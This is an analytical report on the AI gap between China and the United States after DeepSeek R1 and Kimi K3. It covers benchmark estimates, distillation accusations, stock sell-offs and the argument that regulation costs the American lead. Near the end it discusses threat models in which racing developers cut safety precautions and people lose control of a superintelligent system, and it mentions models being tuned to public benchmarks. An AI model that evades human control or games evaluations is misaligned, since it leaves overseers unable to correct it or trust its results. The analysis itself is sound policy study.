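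Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". The evaluation was part of Trump's AI Action Plan, and the government had an obvious interest in that result. The gap also varied greatly by subject, as it had in DeepSeek's own comparison with o1.

Several later estimates are in months. Epoch AI covered Chinese and American models from 2023 to the end of 2025, and in May 2026 it also compared open-weight models with closed ones. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a new open-weight model, that April. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, concentrated on cybersecurity. After Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, a Substack author calculated its delay on two different indexes, in scaling01 (2026), *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

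| Estimate by | What it compares | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models, 2023–2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models, January–May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| UK AISI | Best open-weight and closed models in cybersecurity, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
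| scaling01 | Kimi K3 and American models, Epoch AI's index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 and American models, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |

These figures do not form a single trend, because open-weight models are not the same group as Chinese models and some of the estimates cover only one subject. Comparisons that keep the method fixed are more useful. UK AISI had found a delay of 6 to 10 months in cybersecurity for most of 2025, so its 2026 estimate of 4 to 7 months is a real narrowing. DeepSeek's delay first grew. R1 had been about three months behind, but V3.2, from December 2025, scored 144.6 on Epoch AI's index, about the same as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro eight months earlier. Amodei had predicted this for the period after the crossover point. Other Chinese companies may have done better.

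### Why the estimates disagree

Estimates of how far V4 Pro trailed American models depended heavily on the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own results suggested that it was about as good as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI put the lag at eight months. On two public mathematics tests, V4 Pro scored 97% and 96%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100% and 96%. The difference was much larger on two tests whose questions were not public. V4 Pro scored 46% on abstract reasoning puzzles and 44% at rewriting software in another programming language, while GPT-5.5 scored 79% and 78%.

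A company can train its models for public tests, deliberately or not, and can choose which results to publish. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's score on one of them to check it was running the model properly. That makes its figure more credible than DeepSeek's, even though CAISI belongs to one of the two competing governments.

CAISI combined its scores with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, assuming that the probability of success is

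p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

A model has an even chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. In this version of the method, a model's estimated ability depends on how many of the given tasks it solves, not which ones. CAISI weighted its five subject areas equally, regardless of how many tasks each contained. It converted the abilities to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5 would be expected to solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

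Epoch AI's index uses a similar method, but the index from Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking company, does not. According to scaling01, tasks for AI agents and short programming problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis score, and scaling01 considered the index a measure of everyday usefulness rather than general ability. Kimi K3 was strong at those tasks, which explains why it looked less than two months behind on the Artificial Analysis index and about five months behind on Epoch AI's.

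According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that Kimi K3 had overturned the usual view that China was six to eight months behind. He titled his report "China has caught up in frontier AI". In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz estimated that the model was at least four months behind, and most likely six.

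Tests of hacking ability supported Mowshowitz. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. In a separate test with 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the best American models did so in 20 cases on average. Kimi K3 was still more capable than GLM-5.2, which had been the best open-weight model at such tasks in June.

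All these estimates measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese ones are now. Even if the estimates agreed, Chinese companies might need longer than that to match today's best American model. Based on trends in Epoch AI's index, scaling01 expected them to need 11 months to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April 2026, even though Kimi K3 was only about five months behind by the usual measure.

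The gap in ability can also grow while the delay in months shrinks, because the best models now improve faster. Epoch AI found that the top score on its index had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. At the faster rate, a six-month delay amounts to a gap of seven points instead of three.

The computing gap showed no sign of closing in Epoch AI's figures for 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, the most capable Chinese model when it was released in November, took about as much computation to train as R1. xAI's Grok 4, released in July, took over 100 times as much, according to an estimate that Epoch AI labelled speculative. DeepSeek had recovered on price by April 2026. Its V4 Pro was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

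### Did distillation narrow the gap?

Some Americans instead attributed R1's quality to distillation. Sacks said in his January interview that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but he did not describe the evidence, as Fortune (2025) pointed out. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had such evidence, according to Gizmodo, but it told Fox News only that companies in China and elsewhere were "constantly trying" to distill leading American models.

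If they were right, R1 was weaker evidence that China was catching up. A company with access to a finished model can copy its answers without running the many expensive experiments needed to find out how to make a model better. A company that relies on copying can stay close behind but will find it hard to overtake, and it will fall back if it loses access. Sacks expected American companies to block distillation within months and thought this would slow the "copycat models".

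The accusation is not very convincing as an explanation for R1's reasoning. OpenAI did not show o1's reasoning steps in full, so DeepSeek could not simply have copied them, and R1-Zero had learned to reason without worked solutions. Distillation is a more plausible source of V3's general knowledge and style, because V3's training text contained answers from OpenAI's models. Amodei took no position on the accusation and assumed that DeepSeek had trained its models as it described.

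By 2026, the dispute had grown well beyond DeepSeek. According to scaling01, Anthropic had reported several times that it had traced distillation attacks to Chinese companies. Distillation is a common technique, but the American companies object to competitors using it on their models. Pajot described it in March 2025 as increasingly popular, and DeepSeek openly used it to make R1's smaller versions.

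scaling01 attributed at least some of the Chinese models' progress to distillation but wrote that its exact extent was unknown.

Kimi K3's uneven results are consistent with distillation having a large effect. The Decoder suggested that distillation might be why the model did so well on general benchmarks and so much worse at hacking, and Mowshowitz also thought it was "somewhat distilled". But training aimed at popular benchmarks would produce the same pattern. scaling01 looked for the effect in the data and found that Chinese companies had been improving faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since some point between August and October 2025. Distillation on a larger scale could explain this, but scaling01 did not consider the trend good evidence of it and listed other possible causes, including that companies that are behind can progress more easily because the leader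 has already shown what works.

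## How did the release become an argument against regulation?

On 27 January 2025, the day technology shares fell, Sacks wrote that R1 showed Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI. R1 had been out for a week, and specialists had mostly discussed what it cost and how DeepSeek had built it. Other people drew different lessons, such as the need for tighter export controls or more caution about safety, and most of them had held those views before R1 appeared. Sacks made the same argument against other rules in July 2026, when a new Chinese model topped a coding ranking.

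### Why share prices fell a week later

Few investors paid attention to R1 at first. *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss* (Carew, Cooper and Banerjee, 2025) reported for Reuters that AI shares rose sharply on Wednesday 22 January, two days after the release, on the news of Stargate. According to the newsletter Surface Area, the stock market stayed calm on Thursday and Friday, while AI experts on X had already discussed nearly every question about DeepSeek's spending, owners and methods.

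The news reached a much larger audience over the weekend. Jeffrey Emanuel, a blogger in Brooklyn, had published a 12,000-word case for betting against Nvidia, and DeepSeek was one of its several arguments. He posted it on the Friday and counted 35 readers the next day, according to Slashdot's *One Blogger Helped Spark NVIDIA's $600B Stock Collapse*, which summarises a MarketWatch article. Then two well-known investors, Chamath Palihapitiya and Naval Ravikant, shared it with their 1.8 million and 2.6 million followers. DeepSeek's app also reached first place in Apple's US store, and worry in the industry then "tipped into full-blown panic", according to a New York Times article quoted in The Week's *Chinese AI company DeepSeek rocks the tech world*. By Sunday, many people on social media expected Nvidia's shares to plunge on Monday morning.

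All this happened within about three days, so it is impossible to say how much the essay, the app ranking or the posts contributed to the sell-off. None of them revealed much about the model, since DeepSeek had published V3's training cost a month earlier and R1's prices on the 20th. Investors probably sold because they now saw that Americans were using the app and that other investors were taking the cost figures seriously.

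On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell by just under 17%, to $118.42. The company lost $593 billion in market value, more than twice the previous one-day record for any company on Wall Street, which Nvidia had set in September 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap* gives a slightly lower figure. The Nasdaq, an index with many technology companies, fell by 3.1%. Some data centre suppliers fell further than Nvidia. Vertiv, which builds data centre infrastructure, lost 29.9%, and the power company Vistra lost 28.3%.

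Investors were mainly worried about demand for computing. If a company could build a good model with few chips, its competitors might need fewer chips, data centres and power stations than expected. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, found that some large buyers of chips gained between Friday's close and Monday's. Meta rose 1.9% and Amazon 0.2%, although Microsoft and Alphabet fell. A general fear that China was overtaking American AI would not explain why investors sold power companies and bought Meta. The fall in share prices was therefore poor evidence that the United States was losing its lead, and it had no obvious connection to regulation.

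Nvidia's shares rose by almost 9% on Tuesday, according to Slope of Hope's *Betting Against Nvidia Again*, but remained about 10% below Friday's close. Axios' *The new AI trade emerging after DeepSeek shock* (2025) reported that the company was again worth more than $3 trillion by Thursday. The feared fall in demand did not happen. Nvidia's revenue grew from $44 billion in the quarter to April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter of 2026. Taboga argues that people used much more AI because it became cheaper, and that reasoning models and agents needed more tokens for each task.

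### From a close race to fewer rules

The political reaction to R1 began on Sunday 26 January, when the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called it AI's "Sputnik moment". The United States had responded to Sputnik by greatly expanding its spending on science and space, so the comparison suggested that the country should make a similar effort now, without specifying what kind. In a separate post, Andreessen praised R1 as an impressive breakthrough and, because it was open source, "a profound gift to the world".

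The same weekend, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, called DeepSeek a "wake up call for America". He added that it "doesn't change the strategy", which for him meant racing faster and tightening export controls.

Trump used the same expression on Monday, telling House Republicans at his resort near Miami that DeepSeek should be a "wake-up call" for American industries to concentrate on "competing to win", The Hill reported. He also said a cheaper method could be "very much a positive development", because American companies could get the same result for less money. According to a longer quotation in The Daily Wire, he had boasted of revoking Biden's "destructive" AI regulations just before he turned to DeepSeek, but he did not claim in that passage that either subject proved anything about the other.

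Sacks did make that claim on the same day. According to Fox Business' *Trump crypto czar praises ending of Biden-era executive order*, he wrote on X that R1 pointed to a "very competitive" race with China and bore out Trump's decision to revoke Biden's order. The order, he explained, had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". His argument has four steps:

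1. R1 shows that Chinese companies are close behind American ones.
2. Biden's order slowed American companies down.
3. China did not slow its own companies down in the same way.
4. Keeping the order would therefore have put the American lead at risk.

R1 is evidence only for the first step, because the second and third are claims about regulation in the two countries, which a model's benchmark scores cannot confirm. Meyer (2025), in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*, disputed the third the next day, noting that China had recently adopted extensive safety rules for AI companies. Sacks turned a claim about the gap into one about regulation by using R1 to say which rules had been a mistake, whereas Andreessen, Wang and Trump had used it to call for more effort.

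Sacks was defending a repeal that Trump had made a week earlier to keep a campaign promise, as the Lexington Institute's *Trump Cleans Up AI Policy to Beat China* noted. Sacks could now present the repeal as a response to a widely discussed threat.

On Fox News the next day, he also blamed American companies for China's progress. He said they had become "complacent" and had wasted time on diversity and "woke AI", such as models that produced images of a black George Washington. He again praised the repeal of Biden's rules, saying "we have to do everything we can to win", according to MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative site. However, Fox News pointed out that Trump had left in force a later Biden order to support large data centres and the clean power they needed.

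### What other people concluded

Amodei wanted tighter restrictions on China. He argued in an essay of 29 January that DeepSeek's costs were in line with the usual trend and that its success did not mean export controls had failed. McKay, in *Anthropic's CEO Defends U.S. Export Controls*, summarised him as saying that the controls remained critical to keeping the American lead.

Soon afterwards, Jordan Schneider of the newsletter ChinaTalk asked Amodei in an interview how this fitted with the warnings about racing that he and others concerned about AI safety had given for years. Amodei replied that he still worried about a race. He said that if the two countries were level at every stage, it would be rational for both to keep advancing the technology, and almost nothing would stop them. On this view, a longer American lead is also good for safety, because the leader can slow down without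 falling behind.

Others thought R1 showed that the controls were useless or had even forced Chinese companies to become more inventive. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Meyer it was too early to judge. He said the controls had so far reduced China's training capacity by only 10 to 15% and might need another year or two to have their full effect. If so, R1 could not show whether the controls worked, because DeepSeek had trained it before they were causing a serious shortage.

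Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, went much further. On 29 January he introduced a bill to ban trade in AI technology with China, American investment in Chinese AI, and research by American companies in China or with Chinese companies. *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (Senator Hawley's office, 2025) gives DeepSeek and the fall in technology shares as the background. The bill soon drew an objection much like the one Sacks had made to Biden's order. In *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, Gupta and Reddie (2025) argued that it could stifle American innovation and damage the technical lead it was supposed to protect. The worry about losing the race could therefore be used to argue against a measure aimed at China as well as against safety rules.

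Sacks also saw R1 as a reason to keep building data centres. He told Fox News that American companies would copy DeepSeek's efficient methods, but that there were "still great advantages to having a lot of chips". This argument suited OpenAI, which had announced Stargate six days before the fall. In its reply to Fox News, OpenAI asked to work closely with the government to protect the best American models from competitors and adversaries.

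The case for more spending was less obvious than Sacks made it sound. Robert Trager, of Oxford University's AI governance programme, told Meyer that investors had sold because they thought a company could follow closely behind the leaders and still gain much of the benefit. If so, staying at the frontier would not be worth the far greater cost, though he stressed that nobody yet knew. Itamar Friedman, who runs the Israeli software company Qodo, expected efficiency gains to reach a limit, after which scale would matter again. He still advised the administration to invest in smaller companies and universities, since leading research seemed to need fewer chips than people had thought. He added that open models could be as impressive as those from OpenAI and Anthropic.

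Yoshua Bengio accepted that the race had become closer and considered this dangerous. He warned on 5 February that people were concentrating on who would win, and that competitors in a race tend to cut corners (Clarke, *AI arms race 'risks amplifying the existential dangers of superintelligence'*, 2025). He repeated the warning in Paris the next day when he presented the International AI Safety Report, saying that a frantic race to build ever more powerful AI could have "harmful" effects (Free Malaysia Today, *International report warns against loss of control over AI*, 2025).

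The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, objected to framing AI development as a race. In its newsletter, it called on both countries to prioritise reducing risks, together if possible, arguing that competition without adequate safety rules would increase the incentive to neglect those risks.

Sacks and Bengio agreed that R1 had made the race closer but disagreed about what to fear most. In a closer race, someone who mainly fears that China will have the better AI will see every delay as harmful. But a closer race also puts each company under more pressure to skip precautions, which is a reason for more oversight if the main fear is that companies will build systems they cannot control. R1 provided no evidence about which danger was greater.

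### Did R1 change anyone's mind?

Most of these people had reached their conclusions well before January 2025. Andreessen had been making the China argument since at least June 2023, when he published a long essay defending AI. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2023), he wrote that the "single greatest risk of AI" was that China would achieve global dominance and the West would not. He proposed developing AI as fast as possible and not letting panic limit it.

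A month later, Marc Andreessen said he could have two separate conversations with the same person in Washington (Mollman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. 'go very differently'*). In the first, the government was hostile to technology companies and wanted to damage them. Once he mentioned China's plans, the same person would say that American companies had to succeed. As an investor in such companies, Andreessen had an obvious interest in this, but his account suggests that many officials were open to the argument 18 months before R1.

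Amodei had also stated his position two weeks before R1 came out. On 6 January, Amodei and Pottinger (2025) called for "strong export controls" in *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, published in The Wall Street Journal. Matthew Pottinger was deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term.

In September 2023 Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal proposed a framework for an AI law, which Blumenthal's office published. They wanted companies to obtain licences for advanced general-purpose models from an independent body, which would require them to test the models before release. They also wanted export controls and sanctions to limit the transfer of AI models and hardware to China. Hawley's 2025 bill extended the restrictions on China to research and investment, but the list of bans his office published did not mention licensing. He may still have supported licensing,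 but R1 gave him an occasion to pursue the restrictions on China.

Bengio was one of the most prominent supporters of a moratorium on AI development in 2023, according to OODA Loop's *A 'Godfather of AI' Remains Concerned as Ever About Human Extinction*. His February 2025 warning was consistent with that position.

R1 may have persuaded some legislators and officials who had no firm views, but their opinions are hard to trace. Journalists usually ask for comment from people who have argued for a policy in public for years, and those people are the least likely to change their minds. R1 also affected timing. Hawley introduced his bill nine days after the release and two days after the fall in shares, when it was sure to get attention.

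The clearest change was commercial. OpenAI released a family of open-weight reasoning models in August 2025, though it kept its leading models closed. Taboga counted this release, along with Google's Gemma and Nvidia's Nemotron, as part of American companies' response to Chinese open-weight models. Gemma is weaker evidence, because Google released the first version in February 2024, almost a year before R1.

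### The same argument in July 2026

On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, Sacks wrote on X, "This is how you lose the AI race." He was no longer Trump's AI adviser but co-chaired the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*, he pointed out that a Chinese model had taken first place for the first time on the Frontend Code Arena, which ranks models by blind comparisons of their code for websites and apps. He complained that the United States was meanwhile "tying itself in knots" with bans on new data centres and proposals for federal agencies to approve models before release.

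The ranking covered one kind of programming, but Sacks added that Kimi K3 was at or near the frontier on other benchmarks. It came third on the broader Artificial Analysis index, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Taboga judged it very near the frontier on two tests of work by AI agents. Within days Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index. As in January 2025, Sacks had good evidence that the race was close, but no one could tell from the scores whether American regulation had contributed to that.

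In January 2025 Sacks was defending the decision to repeal an order, but in July 2026 he was trying to prevent new rules. Five weeks before Kimi K3 appeared, Anthropic had proposed that the government should be able to block any frontier model that failed independent safety tests, with penalties linked to a company's worldwide revenue. Axios thought his post might be a reply to that proposal. Sacks accused supporters of such controls of "hysteria" and "fear", and some companies of wanting regulation that would protect them from competition. He preferred safeguards aimed at particular risks.

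Taboga compared how share prices moved around the two releases, using the change from the closing price on the first day of each period to the closing price on the last:

| | R1: 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3: 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large US companies) | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX (semiconductor companies) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
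| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Zhipu AI (China) | No figure | −35.1% |
| MiniMax (China) | No figure | −17.1% |

The broad indexes fell by almost the same amount, but different companies suffered. Taboga attributed this to price. R1 had cost users about a twenty-seventh as much as o1, which made investors doubt that the industry would need so many chips. Kimi K3 cost $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million of output, compared with $5 and $30 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But K3 used many tokens per answer, so running the full set of Artificial Analysis tests cost only 29% less than with GPT-5.6 Sol. To investors, K3 was another good model at roughly the usual price, which was worst for other Chinese developers that sold similar models and had few other products. Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop models but have other large businesses, lost little.

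This explanation is plausible, but the figures alone cannot prove it. Taboga did not separate the effect of the releases from other news and warned against reading the numbers as causal estimates. Companies were publishing quarterly results in both periods. In July 2026, investors were also revaluing semiconductor shares generally, and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. The second period also covers two trading days, while the first covers one. Zhipu and MiniMax had no share prices in January 2025, so it is impossible to check whether their shares would have fallen after R1 too.

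Investors treated the two releases differently because only one suggested that AI needed far less computing power. Sacks reached the same conclusion both times, so it did not depend on what was new about either model.

On 24 July 2026, Nvidia and many other American technology companies, including most of the country's AI developers, signed an open letter supporting open-weight models. Taboga cited the letter for the objections that a general ban on Chinese models would deny Western companies cheap AI and reduce competition.

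Sacks had also made his case without relying on a new Chinese model. In January 2026, six months before Kimi K3, he warned that the United States could lose the race through too much "pessimism" about AI (Bove, 2026, *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*). He was complaining then about AI laws in the American states.

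## Does it follow that regulation would cost the lead?

R1 showed that the American lead was small, but not that the United States would lose it by regulating. In January 2025 American developers faced hardly any binding rules on AI, while DeepSeek, which was catching up, faced more. The argument for light rules still has some force, because a delay of several months matters more when the lead is only a few months. Whether the argument succeeds depends mainly on how bad it would be to come second and how dangerous the technology is.

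Sacks aimed his version at Biden's order. In its general form, the argument makes four claims:

1. The American lead over China is small.
2. Regulation slows AI developers down.
3. China will not slow its own developers down in the same way.
4. Losing the lead would be worse than the harm that regulation prevents.

If all four are true, governments should regulate lightly, at least until the lead is safe. Companies soon used the argument against other rules. In March 2025 OpenAI told the US government that state AI laws could undermine national security, and Google asked for a federal law to override state laws on frontier models. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" and tries to refute it.

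The claim that the lead is small is the easiest to defend, since most measurements put it at four to eight months. One objection is that test scores don't measure other American advantages. According to Abiri, the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, to China's $9.3 billion. Despite these advantages, Chinese models were only months behind.

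### What American and European rules required

Regulation can slow companies down because they have to run the required tests, write the documents and wait for an answer. This is usually hardest on small companies. Abiri, who favours regulation, gives the example of the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law that followed the 2008 financial crisis. It raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, and some small banks stopped offering certain loans.

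American developers of frontier models had no comparable burden in January 2025. The main binding rule, in Biden's order of October 2023, required a company that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations to tell the government about the training, how it protected the model's weights, and what its safety tests had found. Companies did not need a licence, and the order gave no agency the power to block a release. R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so an American company could have used 25 times as much computation without having to report anything.

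Congress had passed no law on the safety of frontier models. NIST had published guidelines on managing AI risks, but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes them as voluntary. California had come closest to a stricter rule with SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that a website financed by Andreessen's investment firm warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024, four months before R1.

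The EU's AI Act had been in force since August 2024, but none of its requirements applied yet when DeepSeek released R1. On 2 February 2025, eight days before the Paris summit, the EU banned a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and began requiring companies to train their staff in using AI. The duties for developers of general-purpose models did not start until August 2025. Most rules for high-risk uses were due later still, and the EU afterwards reopened that timetable.

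These dates make it hard to blame regulation for China's progress in 2024. Biden's order was in force for most of the period in which the gap in test scores closed, but reporting a training run does not delay a model by months, and Sacks named no model that the order had delayed. He could reply that companies feared it would lead to stricter rules, but if that fear had deterred many investors, the United States would hardly have attracted almost twelve times as much private AI investment as China in 2024.

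### Does regulation usually slow companies down?

The lack of strict rules in January 2025 does not show that stricter ones would be harmless. Abiri argues that good rules often make companies faster, but much of his evidence compares faster regulation with slower regulation, rather than with no regulation. For example, companies that Britain's financial regulator allowed to test new products under supervision received authorisation 40% faster than under the usual process. In the United States, the median time for reviewing a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after a series of reforms.

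Abiri also reports that IBM needed 58% less time to clear outside data for use after it adopted common standards for recording where data came from. Those were industry standards rather than legal requirements.

His best evidence is about Europe, which industry groups often present as a warning. The legal scholar Anu Bradford accepts that digital regulation imposes real costs, especially on small companies. But she attributes most of Europe's technological weakness to fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets. If she is right, regulation slows companies down, but other policies matter more for who leads.

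### The Chinese rules on generative AI

China already had binding rules for its own AI companies when Sacks wrote that it would "obviously" not restrict them. The central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public, as DeepSeek did with its app, must register its algorithm with the authorities, pass a security assessment and keep the chatbot's answers in line with "core socialist values".

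Approval could be slow at first. Regulators held back Baidu's ERNIE Bot for about six months while they assessed it, according to Abiri. Approval then became more routine, with eleven companies approved by early September 2023 and 346 services registered by March 2025. Abiri uses ERNIE Bot's delay to show that China regulates AI seriously, but he also argues that regulation need not hold companies up because most leading Chinese models passed within weeks. Both can be true if the early approvals were slow and the later ones quick, but the six-month delay is still evidence that requiring approval before release can set a company back.

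Officials made the measures milder than the first draft by dropping a general licensing requirement and a clause demanding accurate answers, and they said they wanted to support the industry. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar whom Abiri cites, considers Chinese regulation strategically lenient and thinks it may give the country's companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones.

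The Chinese rules also differ in purpose from most Western proposals on frontier models. Zou and Zhang, who study law and communication, say the measures are aimed at services offered to the public, and particularly at the safety of their content. Özcan and colleagues found less emphasis on concerns specific to advanced AI, such as testing a model for abilities its developer did not expect. A company could therefore train and experiment with a model before it had to show regulators that the public version gave acceptable answers.

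*AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, a paper by the consultancy American Global Strategies, describes Chinese industries as "very lightly regulated". That is wrong for chatbots. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that China did not require the kind of safety testing that California had considered. If the United States had introduced such tests, it could not have assumed that China would do the same.

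### What DeepSeek's success can show

DeepSeek came close to OpenAI while working under stricter rules for public chatbots. This disproves the strong claim that a regulated company cannot compete with the best unregulated ones. It also shows that light regulation was not enough to keep American companies far ahead.

DeepSeek's progress under Chinese rules does not show that regulation has no effect on speed. The company might have moved faster without them. It also had the easier task of catching up, as the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). Filtering a chatbot's political answers is also a different burden from waiting for outside experts to test a model for dangerous abilities.

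DeepSeek said its biggest bottleneck was access to chips, as Meyer reported the day after the market fall. OpenAI had more chips and money and faced different rules, so comparing the two companies cannot isolate the effect of regulation. Better evidence would come from similar companies under different rules, or from the same companies before and after a rule changed.

### What is a short lead worth?

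Abiri thinks a country gains little by giving up safety rules for a lead that disappears within months. He relies partly on the percentage gap in Chatbot Arena ratings, which is meaningless, but the estimates of the lead in months also support him. Methods spread through published research, leaks and employees who change jobs. Open models keep returning to within months of the leaders, a pattern that *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian research institute oiip, compares to a rubber band.

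Abiri also argues that deregulation makes countries less secure, in the near term by leaving them more exposed to cyberattacks and mass-produced disinformation. As models improve, they could help small groups make biological weapons, and companies might later release systems that nobody can control. These dangers cross borders, because people in other countries can misuse an American model with weak safeguards. When each country drops its rules for fear of the other, both become more vulnerable. He calls this "mutually assured deregulation", after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction.

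Supporters of light rules can reasonably reply that if the lead is only six months, a rule that delays each new model by six months uses up all of it. A short lead is therefore also a reason to avoid delays. And because the danger crosses borders, a country that regulates alone bears the full burden of its rules but remains exposed to models from elsewhere. In its March 2025 submission, Google complained more generally that policymakers had focused too much on risks and often ignored what misguided rules could do to innovation and competitiveness.

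Some people also believe that a lead of a few months could become permanent. If AI systems can do AI research, the leading company's models could help build better models, which would help build even better ones, until no rival could catch up. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the survival of the free world depended on winning such a race.

But if AI could become that powerful, losing control of it would also be more dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three ways a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could end badly. Only the first, that the United States could lose the race, is an argument for going faster. The other two are that the fear of losing could lead to war and that people could lose control of the winning system.

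Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser in Trump's White House, has called the idea that human-level general AI is imminent "a distraction". If he is right, safety rules for frontier models prevent less harm, but being a few months behind China also matters less. It is inconsistent to claim that AI is powerful enough to decide the balance of power and then treat it as an ordinary product when discussing safety.

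*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) separates these two considerations in a mathematical model, with one variable for the winner's advantage and another for the harm from a superintelligence that nobody controls. Countries either pause or race, and racing carries an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe. The paper argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium even if they don't trust each other's intentions. But a reader who thinks the true risk is 0.1% has little reason to accept that conclusion.

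### A model of how rivals give up safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how a close race can push competitors into risks that none of them would take alone. In its model, several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

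The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. Its expected value is then about s − Δ. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the second team. Overtaking stops being worthwhile when the two are equal:

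s − Δ = s(1 − e), which gives s = Δ/e

The leader can afford to be this safe but no safer. If Δ is larger than e, it can be completely safe. With an enmity of 0.5, a wide and a narrow gap lead to very different results:

| | Wide gap | Narrow gap |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's advantage (Δ) | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Leader's safety (Δ/e) | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Value to the second team of staying behind | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 |
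| Value to the second team of overtaking | 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 | 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05 |
| Probability of disaster | 20% | 90% |

If the leader with the narrow gap tried to keep its safety at 0.8, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.75. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.75 to the second team, far more than the 0.4 it would get by staying behind. So the leader cuts its precautions, and the risk rises to 90% even though both teams would prefer a safer race.

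Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing more can make the race more dangerous. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2. If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, their formulas give no risk of disaster. Each team expects to win half the time, and cutting safety improves its chances too little to be worth the danger. If each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 33%, because weak teams take risks. If both capabilities are public, the risk is 42%, because the leader takes risks whenever the other team is close behind, even if both are strong.

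The order of the risks can change. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, the risk is 67% when capabilities are public and 78% when each team knows only its own. The risk is still lowest, at 50%, when teams don't know any capabilities, including their own.

DeepSeek published R1's weights and test results, which showed its competitors how close it was. In this model, a leader that had believed it was far ahead becomes less careful when it gets such news. We can't use the model to estimate how large this effect was in January 2025, because nobody has measured the enmity between the companies or how much speed they gain by giving up safety.

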